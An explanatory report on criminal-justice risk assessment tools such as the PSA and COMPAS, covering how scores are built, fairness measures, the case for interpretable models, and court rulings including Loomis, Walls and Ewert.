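# Interpretable Models in Criminal-Justice Risk Assessment: Transparency Rules and the Evidence on Racial Disparity

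## What risk assessment tools are and how they are judged

A criminal-justice risk assessment tool uses statistics to estimate how likely a person is to be rearrested, be reconvicted or miss a court date. Researchers build one by using records of many past cases to find which facts about a person were associated with the outcome, then combining those facts into a score that can be calculated for new cases. Courts, prisons and probation offices in the United States and several other countries use these scores when deciding whom to release, whom to hold and how closely to supervise people.

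Most of the debate over these tools concerns transparency and race. Some makers keep their formulas secret, and other formulas are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a person jailed partly because of a score may be unable to check it. Police in the United States also arrest Black people at higher rates than white people, and a formula that uses criminal records may carry that difference into the next decision even if race is not an input. Many researchers want courts to replace black boxes, whose calculations outsiders and sometimes even their makers cannot follow, with interpretable models, whose full calculations a person can read and repeat by hand or from a chart. Interpretable models directly address the lack of transparency, but their effect on racial disparity is much less clear, because a formula can be easy to read and still reproduce a racial gap.

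### Where courts and prisons use the tools

Wang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, trace the practice of risk assessment to the early 1900s. Today the tools are used most often at bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp (2024), in *Revising the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA)*, cite a survey in which about two-thirds of the responding US counties used a pretrial tool. The federal courts have their own tool, the PTRA, which uses eleven items covering the charge, criminal history, age, education, work, housing and drug use to sort people into five risk categories. A pretrial officer considers the category along with a wider investigation before making a recommendation to the judge.

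The scores are also used later in a case. Judges sometimes see them at sentencing, although Wang and colleagues describe this use as minor compared with bail and parole. Prisons use them to choose a security level, and federal prisons have their own points-based tool, PATTERN. Probation and parole offices use them to decide who gets close supervision. Oregon, for example, scores people on probation or leaving prison for three outcomes: a new felony conviction within three years, a new arrest for a crime against a person, and a new arrest for a property crime. Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have similar tools.

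Risk assessment tools usually produce a number, but the same number can mean different things on different tools. On the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used American pretrial tool, a 6 is the highest score. The US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance gives the example of a tool on which a 6 may correspond to a 60% risk, because 60% of the people with that score reoffended in the study that tested it. COMPAS, a commercial tool, ranks people against a reference population called the norm group. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the software divides the norm group's scores into ten equal parts, so a 6 puts a person above roughly half of that group. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The agency chooses the norm group, and Northpointe warns that if the group is very violent, a low rank need not mean a low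 risk of violence.

### Points scores, questionnaires and machine-learned models

Many of the tools in use are checklists whose items are scored and added up. In *How Risk Scores Are Built*, Hamilton distinguishes tools that weight every item equally, such as the Ohio Risk Assessment System, from those that weight each item by how strongly it was linked to the outcome in past data. If the weights are a few small whole numbers and the total converts into a risk level, the tool is a points score, the simplest kind of interpretable model.

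The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Its factors and points are public and the tool is free, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the organisation that supports courts in using it. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and more than a hundred counties and cities elsewhere. New York City uses a different tool. *Updating the Data* (2026), from the city's Criminal Justice Agency (CJA), links to an online version that shows all eight factors with the reasoning and scoring for each. Unlike the PSA's score, New York's leads to a recommendation on release. For the PSA, local officials write a separate matrix that matches scores to conditions of release.

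COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is the best-known proprietary questionnaire. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, first developed it in 1998. The *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (equivant, 2019) describes it as part of a software suite with modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison and parole. Besides criminal record, the questions cover friends, housing, money, boredom and work.

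Sources disagree about how many of the answers affect the risk score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, put the questionnaire at up to 137 variables. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to a 2018 article that had used the same figure, says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the other items measure needs, such as treatment for addiction. The two counts are closer than they look because several of the inputs are scales, each calculated from multiple answers. A table in Northpointe's 2012 guide lists 28 items for the violent-risk score and 25 for the general one.

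Building a machine-learned model leaves more of the choices to an algorithm. The analyst supplies past cases and a list of possible inputs, and the program selects which inputs to use, where to put the cut-offs and how to combine the results. The resulting model may well be a black box. A random forest, for instance, pools the votes of hundreds of decision trees, too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. But some learning methods are designed to produce models that people can read. Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on records from Florida and Kentucky, and some of their interpretable models fit on a single page as a table, much as the PSA does. These were research models; the tools in the study that courts actually used were COMPAS and the PSA. Knowing that a model is machine-learned therefore doesn't tell us whether people can understand it.

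### Scoring one defendant

The PSA produces separate scores for missing court, any new arrest and a new violent arrest. APPR calls the second New Criminal Arrest, while some courts still use the older name, New Criminal Activity. Both names refer to an arrest or citation during pretrial release for an offence that can carry jail.

This example uses an invented defendant, a 22-year-old man arrested for shoplifting while on release awaiting trial on another charge. He has one conviction, for a misdemeanour, for which he was sentenced to 20 days in jail and served ten. Eight months ago he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, and the court issued a warrant. The points below come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

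| Factor | Points available | This defendant | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | 22 or younger: 2; 23 or older: 0 | 22 | 2 |
| Pending charge at the time of the arrest | Yes: 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | Yes: 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes: 1 | No | 0 |
| Prior violent conviction | One or two: 1; three or more: 2 | None | 0 |
| Failure to appear in the past two years | One: 1; two or more: 2 | One | 1 |
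| Prior sentence to incarceration | Yes: 2 | Yes | 2 |
| **Total** | **Maximum 13** | | **9** |

Staff fill this in using only adult court and criminal records, without an interview. His age and the pending charge bring his score to 5 points, the misdemeanour raises it to 6, and the missed hearing raises it to 7. Under Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff count a hearing even if it was missed because of a hospital stay, and the explanation is something to raise with the judge. The jail term brings the total to 9, because any single sentence of 14 days or more counts, regardless of the time actually served.

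The last step converts points to the six-level scale. No points gives a 1; 1 or 2 points give a 2; 3 or 4 give a 3; 5 or 6 give a 4; 7 or 8 give a 5; and 9 to 13 give a 6. The man in our example scores 6, the highest level, with no felony and no violence on his record. On the other two scales, he gets 4 points for missing court, which convert to a 4 out of 6, and 2 points for violent arrest, too few to trigger the tool's "violence flag".

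His lawyer can also work out by hand how close he is to the cutoff. He would have had 7 points and a score of 5 if he had been 23, or if the judge had imposed two ten-day sentences instead of one twenty-day sentence.

Definitions of the risk factors vary from place to place. APPR's sheet refers to charges pending at the time of the arrest, whereas New Mexico Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Definitions* (2023) refers to those pending at the time of the alleged offence. The answers can differ for someone arrested months after the event, and a pending charge is worth three points. New Mexico also excludes violations of city and county ordinances, while Arizona counts those that can carry jail.

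### Three ways a tool can be opaque

Rudin and colleagues object to COMPAS because it is complicated and because it is proprietary, two separate objections that people often treat as one. Even if the formula were simple and public, the defendant might never see the answers that somebody entered about him.

Secrecy does not require complexity. Northpointe's 2012 guide sets out the violent-risk score as a sum of five terms, which in ordinary notation is

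*score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance*

Anyone with the five weights and the five values could do that sum by hand, but the guide gives only the letter *w* in place of the weights. Rudin and colleagues point out that the documentation also lists which questionnaire answers go into each of the three scales in the formula, but not how the answers are combined. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man who was first arrested at 33 and has several past arrests for assault and other violent offences scores in the third decile. The same man would score in the eighth if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. A defendant can gather from this that youth counts heavily against him, but he can't find out how heavily or check that the software calculated his own score correctly.

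Publishing the weights would solve that problem, but it would do little to make a complex model easier to understand. If a county published every branch of a 500-tree random forest, a defence lawyer with the right software could change one answer and rerun the model. That would be of some use, but the lawyer still could not find the reasons for the score by reading the model.

Even the PSA can produce wrong scores that go unchallenged if its inputs are not disclosed. APPR advises courts to give the scores to the person charged, the judge and the lawyers on both sides, but the scores don't show the answers used to calculate them. For example, a clerk might record a failure to appear for a day when the defendant was in a county jail. The PSA's rules exclude such absences, but only someone who sees the entry can object. Rudin and colleagues point to documented cases in which wrong criminal-history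 data produced wrong COMPAS scores, and the people affected could not correct the errors once the decision was made. They note that data errors have affected transparent tools too, and that at least one error contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

### Measuring accuracy in two groups

A tool could be open in all these respects and still predict badly, or predict better for one group than for another. Researchers test a tool by comparing its scores with a label, the recorded outcome it is meant to predict, usually rearrest or reconviction. The label is a proxy for behaviour that nobody observes directly. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, rearrest will overstate that group's offending relative to the other's, a problem called label bias. Outcomes are also missing for people held in jail, who have no chance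 to miss court or be rearrested outside. Of the 243,454 federal defendants with PTRA scores in Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp's data, 114,827 were released before trial, and the outcome data cover only them.

To illustrate the usual measures, this section uses an invented tool that rates each of 200 people, 100 in each of two groups, as high or low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High rating, new arrest | 30 | 15 |
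| High rating, no new arrest | 20 | 10 |
| Low rating, new arrest | 10 | 15 |
| Low rating, no new arrest | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate | 40 of 100 = 40% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 = 33% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 30 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 30 of 50 = 60% | 15 of 25 = 60% |
| New arrests among low ratings | 10 of 50 = 20% | 15 of 75 = 20% |
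| AUC | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest. The false positive rate is the share with a high rating among people who had no new arrest. The false negative rate is the share with a low rating among people who had a new arrest. Positive predictive value is the share who had a new arrest among people with a high rating.

A tool is calibrated when a given score corresponds to the same outcome rate in every group. The tool in the table is calibrated, because a high rating means a 60% chance of a new arrest in either group and a low rating means a 20% chance. But among people with no new arrest, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to have been rated high. Group A has 50 high ratings and Group B has 25, and in both groups 40% of the people rated high have no new arrest. That makes 20 people in Group A and 10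 in Group B, and Group A also has fewer people without a new arrest overall. Whether the tool seems fair depends on which of these measures one uses, and the dispute over COMPAS that began in 2016 was largely a disagreement of this kind.

AUC, the "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Group A has 40 people with a new arrest and 60 without, which makes 2,400 possible pairs. The person with the new arrest has the higher rating in 1,200 pairs, and the two ratings tie in 1,000, so the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or 0.71. In Northpointe's guide, an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 counts as modest to moderate accuracy, and 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong.

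AUC depends only on the order of the risk estimates, so a tool can have a high AUC even when its estimates are badly wrong. If the estimates for Group A were accurate and someone halved them all, the ranking within the group and its AUC would stay the same, but every estimate would be half what it should be.

### Predictive bias and disparate impact

Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, draw a distinction that public debate about these tools often misses. A tool has predictive bias when the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in different groups. The invented tool has no predictive bias, even though it rates Group A as riskier on average. Any accurate tool will produce different average scores if one group has a higher outcome rate, whether because its members offend more or because police catch them more often.

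The standard check is a regression that goes back to work by Cleary in 1968. The analyst first predicts the outcome from the score alone, then adds group membership, and then adds a term that lets the score's slope differ between groups. If the additions improve the prediction, the relationship between score and outcome differs between groups. But the check assumes that the recorded outcomes are accurate, so a tool trained and tested on skewed arrest records can pass it.

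Disparate impact means a larger racial gap in the decisions of judges and officials, such as detention, sentence or release, than existed without the tool. Suppose a court starts to detain everyone with a high rating in the table above. It will hold 50 people from Group A and 25 from Group B, a gap of 25 percentage points. If judges held 45 and 30 before the tool arrived, the gap has grown from 15 points, and a calibrated tool has had a disparate impact. If they held 65 and 30, the gap has shrunk from 35 points. The scores, error rates and AUC are the same in both cases. Even a badly biased score has no impact if every judge ignores it. Lawson and colleagues therefore regard a comparison with decisions made before a tool arrived as the gold standard for studying disparate impact.

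## The argument for interpretable models in court, and the objections

Much of the case for interpretable models in court comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. Researchers often answer complaints about black boxes with a post-hoc explanation, which is a separate, simpler account of what the black box did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin rejects that compromise and argues that if a prediction can deprive someone of their liberty, it should come from a model that people can read. Some premises of her argument are stronger than others.

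### Why an explanation can't replace the model

If an explanation matched a black box's prediction for every possible defendant, the court could discard the black box and use the readable explanation instead. So if a black box is too complex to replace, any simple explanation must get its predictions wrong for some defendants. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. For 1,000 defendants, it would get the model's prediction wrong for 100.

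A court could find those 100 by comparing the two outputs. An explanation that gives the right prediction for the wrong reason is harder to detect. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race, though both inputs are correlated with race in the data Rudin has worked with. A rule that predicts arrest because a person is Black might therefore match most of such a model's predictions. A judge who read that rule would wrongly believe the model used race.

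An explanation can also err in the opposite direction, by making a discriminatory model appear neutral, and this error matters more for racial disparity. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, survey more than 300 publications on whether explanations treat groups fairly. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, among others, showing that a designer can deliberately produce this error in two of the most widely used explanation methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each one changes it, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Both methods test the model on altered versions of a case, so a designer can build a model that behaves neutrally on the altered cases and discriminates on real ones. Aïvodji and colleagues named a related practice "fairwashing", in which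 someone builds a fair-looking stand-in for an unfair model.

These experiments show what a dishonest designer could do, but they are not evidence that any vendor of a court tool has done it. Popoola and Sheppard think that even with an honest designer, no post-hoc method can certify that a model applies the same logic to both groups, because the data cannot settle that question without assumptions about what causes what.

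Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, has developed the argument further with Rudin. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) add that different explanation methods regularly give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that explanations tend to be wrong in cases close to the cut-off. Defendants in those cases have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

A counterfactual explanation can be exactly true of a black-box model. It gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as "if you had been 23, your score would have been 5 instead of 6", and anyone who can rerun the model can check it. Rudin objects that this tells the court too little. The smallest change differs from one person to the next, and it doesn't show a judge how to weigh facts outside the database. For example, a judge who knows that a defendant has just started drug treatment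 has no way to compare that fact with the points for age or past convictions.

### Checking the inputs and the weights

The next premise is that the person being scored should be able to check the facts behind the score and dispute how much each one counts. Garrett bases this on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which entitles people to notice of the government's reasons and a chance to answer them. "A black box system offers no notice," he said in Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026). *Position* (Rane, 2025), a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, makes a similar argument about automated decisions in general.

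Criminal records contain many errors and gaps that a defendant could look for. Garrett and Rudin cite a review by Virginia's sentencing commission in which 35% of cases lacked the defendant's race and 49% of drug cases lacked the type of drug. They also describe a case in which police arrested a man on a warrant that the court had recalled months earlier, because nobody had updated the sheriff's database.

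Rudin argues that long questionnaires make data-entry errors more likely, and she counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). About 7% would if they had only the seven items on the PSA's new-arrest scale.

But the 1% is an assumed rate, and most COMPAS items don't affect the risk score. In a reply to commentators, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) write that no more than 26 items affect the violent-risk score. That lowers the share of forms with a relevant error to about 23%, still more than three times the figure for the PSA.

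Rudin also expects interpretable models to reveal faults before anyone relies on them. Her main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by examining the results, finding errors in the data and correcting false assumptions about how the records were created. This is one engineer's account of a single project outside criminal justice, but court records have many of the same defects.

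A readable formula also lets users see which factors it leaves out. Garrett and Rudin point out that the PSA's new-arrest scale does not include the current charge, which may surprise the judicial officers who use it. According to Rudin, COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, and many judges may not know that. A judge who wrongly assumes that the score already reflects a serious charge may give the charge too little weight.

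The remaining premise is that courts lose no accuracy by choosing a readable model. Rudin writes that she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. Garrett and Rudin offer a theoretical reason. When chance plays a large part in an outcome, as it does in rearrest, many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The argument depends heavily on this premise, and much of the evidence for it comes from Rudin's own research group. If the premise is false, a court has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a score that the defendant can check.

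Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Garrett and Rudin go further for criminal cases and would require the government to justify any black box by showing something like a compelling state interest. They accept that a future system might predict well enough to meet that burden.

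### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

In July 2016 New York's parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rodríguez had been in prison for 26 years, since he was sixteen, for his part in an armed robbery in which a car-dealership employee died. He had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer then working with the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017).

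New York's version of COMPAS used two inputs on prison conduct: the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, which asked whether the prisoner appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The staff member who assessed Rodríguez ticked "yes".

Rodríguez could see that answer but not how much it counted, because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret. So he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man had the same answers except on question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner and changed only that answer, from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

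In September the staff member agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old one, and this time the board granted parole. The board had cited the same "high risk" rating when it refused him six months earlier, so the rating alone can't account for the refusal, and it is hard to know how much it mattered. Wexler argued in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017) that Rodríguez might have gone home much earlier if he had been able to examine and contest the calculation.

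He had the inputs, which he needed to find the error. To prove his point on paper, he would also have needed the formula. He could then have recalculated the score with a "no" and shown the board the result, without depending on other prisoners to share their forms. Even then, he would have needed someone with the duty to correct the score, because the prison had already admitted the mistake and left it in place.

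A published formula might have done more good before Rodríguez was assessed, because anyone reading it could have seen that one evaluator's opinion was enough to move a prisoner from one end of the scale to the other. Rodríguez found that some men with recent violence on their records had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

His case is evidence against secrecy, but little evidence against complexity. Rudin herself thinks, based on its documentation, that COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if its owner published it. In 2023 Martha Rayner, a law professor at Fordham University, was still criticising the parole board's version of COMPAS for its lack of transparency, according to Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023).

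### Confidential audits

A vendor could let independent experts examine its model in confidence instead of publishing it. In a related defence, which Rudin, Wang and Coker quote, Northpointe says that every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring.

An audit is enough for some purposes, and the auditor may not need the formula. Alexandra Chouldechova of Carnegie Mellon University, commenting on Rudin's work with Wang and Coker, pointed to studies of a health-care algorithm and of face-analysis software in which simple statistics were enough to expose obvious unfairness. Similarly, an auditor who has the scores, the outcomes and each person's race can answer many questions about race and risk scores by calculating error rates and calibration for every group, without seeing the model's weights. Rudin and her co-authors reply that readable models are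 desirable for other reasons, including the risk of typing errors, due process and the judge's need to add outside information. That is a fair answer, but it means the case for readability doesn't rest mainly on detecting disparity.

An audit of thousands of cases can't show whether a clerk entered one defendant's record correctly. The agency's access doesn't solve this either, because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, "the agency" doesn't include the person who was scored. Garrett and Rudin would accept vetting by independent researchers as a minimum where the government has a strong reason for secrecy, such as national security. They still think defence lawyers need a glass box, their term for an interpretable model.

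Experience with other forensic tools suggests that a few approved reviewers can miss many problems. Garrett and Rudin report that the statistics the FBI used to weigh DNA matches contained simple mathematical errors for more than fifteen years, and that outsiders could not find them because the FBI had not published the figures. New York City's medical examiner kept its DNA software's code secret until a federal judge ordered the city to give it to one defendant. According to Washington Monthly, his experts quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

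### Trade secrets

Vendors argue that if they have to disclose their methods, competitors will copy them and nobody will invest in new tools. Rudin sees no clear way for a company to profit from a few simple rules that anyone can copy, whereas it can license a secret model for years. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, and expects universities and charitable foundations to do some of the work. The PSA was developed in much this way. A philanthropy paid for it, and courts use it free of charge. She concedes that a rule against black boxes could discourage companies from useful work if lawmakers applied it too broadly.

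Wexler argues for a narrower solution, in which criminal courts could order companies to show their secrets to the defense under a protective order, with penalties for leaks. Judges often do this in civil lawsuits. The makers of STRmix, a DNA-analysis program, claimed 54% of the US market in 2017 and already gave defendants access to its source code on those terms. The maker of its main rival, TrueAllele, told courts that disclosure would ruin the business. STRmix's developer said that his business depended more on training and support than on the code.

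Wexler acknowledges that protective orders have limits. Some people violate them, and in a small industry the defence's expert may work for a competitor. When a federal judge ordered Coca-Cola to reveal its formula in a contract dispute, the company conceded some of the disputed facts instead of complying. For parole and prison decisions, publication is the simpler remedy. A protective order would have been little use to Rodríguez, who was writing to a prison supervisor and had no trial judge to ask for one.

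Garrett and Rudin question whether the government should protect these profits at all. They see no reason for public agencies to pay for a secret product unless someone has shown that it performs better than a readable one. Northpointe's position may have shifted by 2020, when Rudin and her co-authors wrote that the company was trying to make its model public under a patent.

### Gaming the score

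Law enforcement keeps some methods secret because the guilty could avoid tax audits or airport searches if they could predict them. Similarly, if defendants knew how a risk score worked, they might learn to answer the questionnaire in whatever way lowers their score. Rudin replies that a tool people can game probably has a design fault. If a score measures the right things, people can improve it only by doing something worthwhile, just as a better credit score ought to mean that someone has become a more reliable borrower.

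Her reply doesn't apply to the inputs that matter most in court. A defendant can't make himself older or undo a past conviction, so publishing the weights for age and criminal record helps him neither cheat nor improve. The objection is stronger for questions about friends, money or boredom, because a defendant can lie about those once he knows which answers count. That is a reason to rely on records or to verify the answers.

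If the weights were published, an evaluator would also know how much question 19 counted and could use that knowledge to help or harm a prisoner. Keeping the weights secret doesn't remove that power and only makes it harder for the prisoner to notice how the evaluator has used it.

### Opaque judges

It can seem inconsistent to demand more openness from a formula than from a judge. Judges don't disclose how much weight they give each factor, and their stated reasons are an account of a hidden process that may leave out what really influenced them.

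Rudin, Wang and Coker agree that a human decision-maker is a black box. They conclude that courts should use statistical tools because they think judges deciding without data are more biased and less consistent than a model that people can inspect and adjust. But this argument doesn't support using a secret tool, because the defendant, who already can't examine the judge's private reasoning, couldn't examine the score either.

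In *Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing, reassured that they remained free to discount the score. Garrett found this ironic, because a judge who doesn't know how the software produced the score is no better placed than the defence to decide when to discount it. Rudin and her co-authors expect such a judge to ignore the score or follow it more or less blindly. With a readable score, the judge can at least see which facts it already includes and adjust for the others. Experiments can test whether real judges do this well.

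### Readable but unjust

An interpretable model can use any factor, including age and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker discuss a small model that predicts arrest for any man aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. Anybody can follow it, but many people would think it wrong to hold a young man in jail because of his age and sex. They say they are not recommending this model, but using it to show that people can criticise it because they can see what it does.

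Chouldechova was less confident that seeing the formula is enough. She argued that if the training data misrepresent one group, the resulting bias may be no easier to find in a simple model than in a black box. For example, the weight on prior arrests doesn't show how police came to make those arrests. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan have argued that simplicity can itself create inequity. Rudin and her co-authors answer that many models are about equally accurate on the same data, so developers can search among them for one that is both simple and fair.

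The effects of a risk score can depend heavily on its inputs and its legal role. In Louisiana, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reports, a new state law gives much of the parole board's power to a score called TIGER, preventing thousands of prisoners from getting early release. The score relies on factors prisoners can't change and ignores their efforts to rehabilitate themselves, so even a prisoner who could read every weight in such a formula would have no way to improve their score. Civil rights lawyers expect it to harm Black prisoners most, because it measures factors that already differ by race.

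In his recent *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process*, Garrett argues that due process requires the government's AI systems to be interpretable and tested for reliability. Both requirements concern the quality of the tool. He and Rudin are now writing about reliability testing.

Jessica Eaglin, a law professor at Cornell, thinks this focus is too narrow. Her 2025 essay *Opening the Black Box* cites Garrett and Rudin as an example of a settled habit among legal scholars, who use "black box" to mean the technology and leave their assumptions about society unexamined. She describes the proposals to fix the technology or the law as fruitful but potentially limiting. She worries that a debate about repairing or abolishing algorithms draws attention away from the legal and social structures that keep racial inequality in place. She does not argue for secret scores, and Garrett and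 Rudin do not claim that a readable score would end racial inequality. But a county could adopt the clearest formula available and still police, charge and jail people as it did before.

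## What the law requires to be disclosed

Garrett and Rudin think the US Constitution already supports a defendant's claim to a readable model, but courts have so far required less. In the best-known ruling, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence over his objection that he couldn't see how COMPAS had scored him.

### Eric Loomis and the written warnings

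Prosecutors in La Crosse County charged Loomis with five offences, alleging that he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement let the judge consider the other three charges when choosing a sentence.

The judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited the risk assessment as one of his reasons for ruling out probation. He imposed consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

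Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. Defendants have a due process right to be sentenced on accurate information, and earlier cases had given them access to the background report so that they could correct it. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court sided with a man sentenced to death partly because of material his lawyers never saw. Loomis argued that he was in a similar position because Northpointe treated the COMPAS weights as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him, and that it took his sex into account.

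The justices thought the comparison with *Gardner* was imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same copy of the assessment. It listed 21 questions with their answers, which recorded 12 past arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Loomis could check those answers and argue from other evidence that the scores were wrong.

The COMPAS calculation itself went unchecked, and neither side could establish how it used sex. The state said that COMPAS compared men with a norm group of men, while Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The justices approved the use of sex as an aid to accuracy without finding out which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She also thought the court was wrong to refuse Northpointe's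 request to file a brief about the tool.

Under the ruling, a judge may use COMPAS to divert low-risk people from prison, to help decide whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. The permitted and prohibited uses are hard to separate, because if a judge concludes, partly from the score, that a defendant can't be supervised safely in the community, the usual alternative is prison.

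The court also ordered that any background report with a COMPAS score must carry a written notice of these limits and five warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can pick out high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
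- The tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The developers intended COMPAS for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings learns that the tool may overrate the risk posed by minority defendants, but not by how much or whether the problem affects the person in court. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, a distinction that an appeal court would find hard to enforce. The trial judge in Loomis's case said he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The justices accepted this and let the sentence stand, although the trial judge had never seen the five warnings.

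The ruling imposed no duty on Northpointe and set no penalty for leaving the warnings out. A defendant could ask for resentencing, but the request may well fail if the judge says the score made no difference. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### The full answer sheet in Kansas

A defendant won more the following year in the Kansas Court of Appeals' *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017). Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the sentencing rules called for probation, but the court still had to decide who would supervise him. He scored as high risk on a questionnaire, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), and Kansas reserves its community corrections programme for people who score as moderate risk or above.

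He thought this was wrong, because his earlier convictions were for nonviolent misdemeanours and he had no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the whole assessment and received the cover page, which gave totals for broad areas. The trial judge refused to release the rest. State law gives lawyers access to "diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that only a medical provider could write one.

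The appeal court held that the assessment was part of the background report, which the law already required the judge to share. It also found a violation of due process, because the judge could not have ordered community corrections without the score and so had to use information that Walls had no chance to dispute. A judge in this position can't defend the sentence, as the judge in Loomis did, by saying that the score made no difference. The court vacated the sentence and told the trial court to hand over every question, answer and item score before sentencing Walls again.

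The order left out proprietary material, which Walls had not requested. This may matter little for the LSI-R, a checklist whose total is the sum of its item scores, because a lawyer who has those scores can repeat the addition. The same order applied to COMPAS would disclose the answers but not the weights, which is roughly what Glenn Rodríguez already had in New York. The decision is also unpublished, so other Kansas courts don't have to follow it.

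### Canada's duty to check accuracy

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether assessment tools predicted equally well for different groups, a question neither American court asked. The prison service had used several psychological and statistical tools to make decisions about Jeffrey Ewert, a federal prisoner who is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He complained about the lack of research establishing that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, not about secrecy.

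The court decided the case on the basis of a duty in Canada's corrections statute. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* explains that the prison service must take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate, up to date and complete. According to Law Times, the judges held that a tool's results count as "information", so the duty covers the score as well as the facts behind it. They also took seriously a long-standing concern that the tools could widen the gap between Indigenous prisoners and others.

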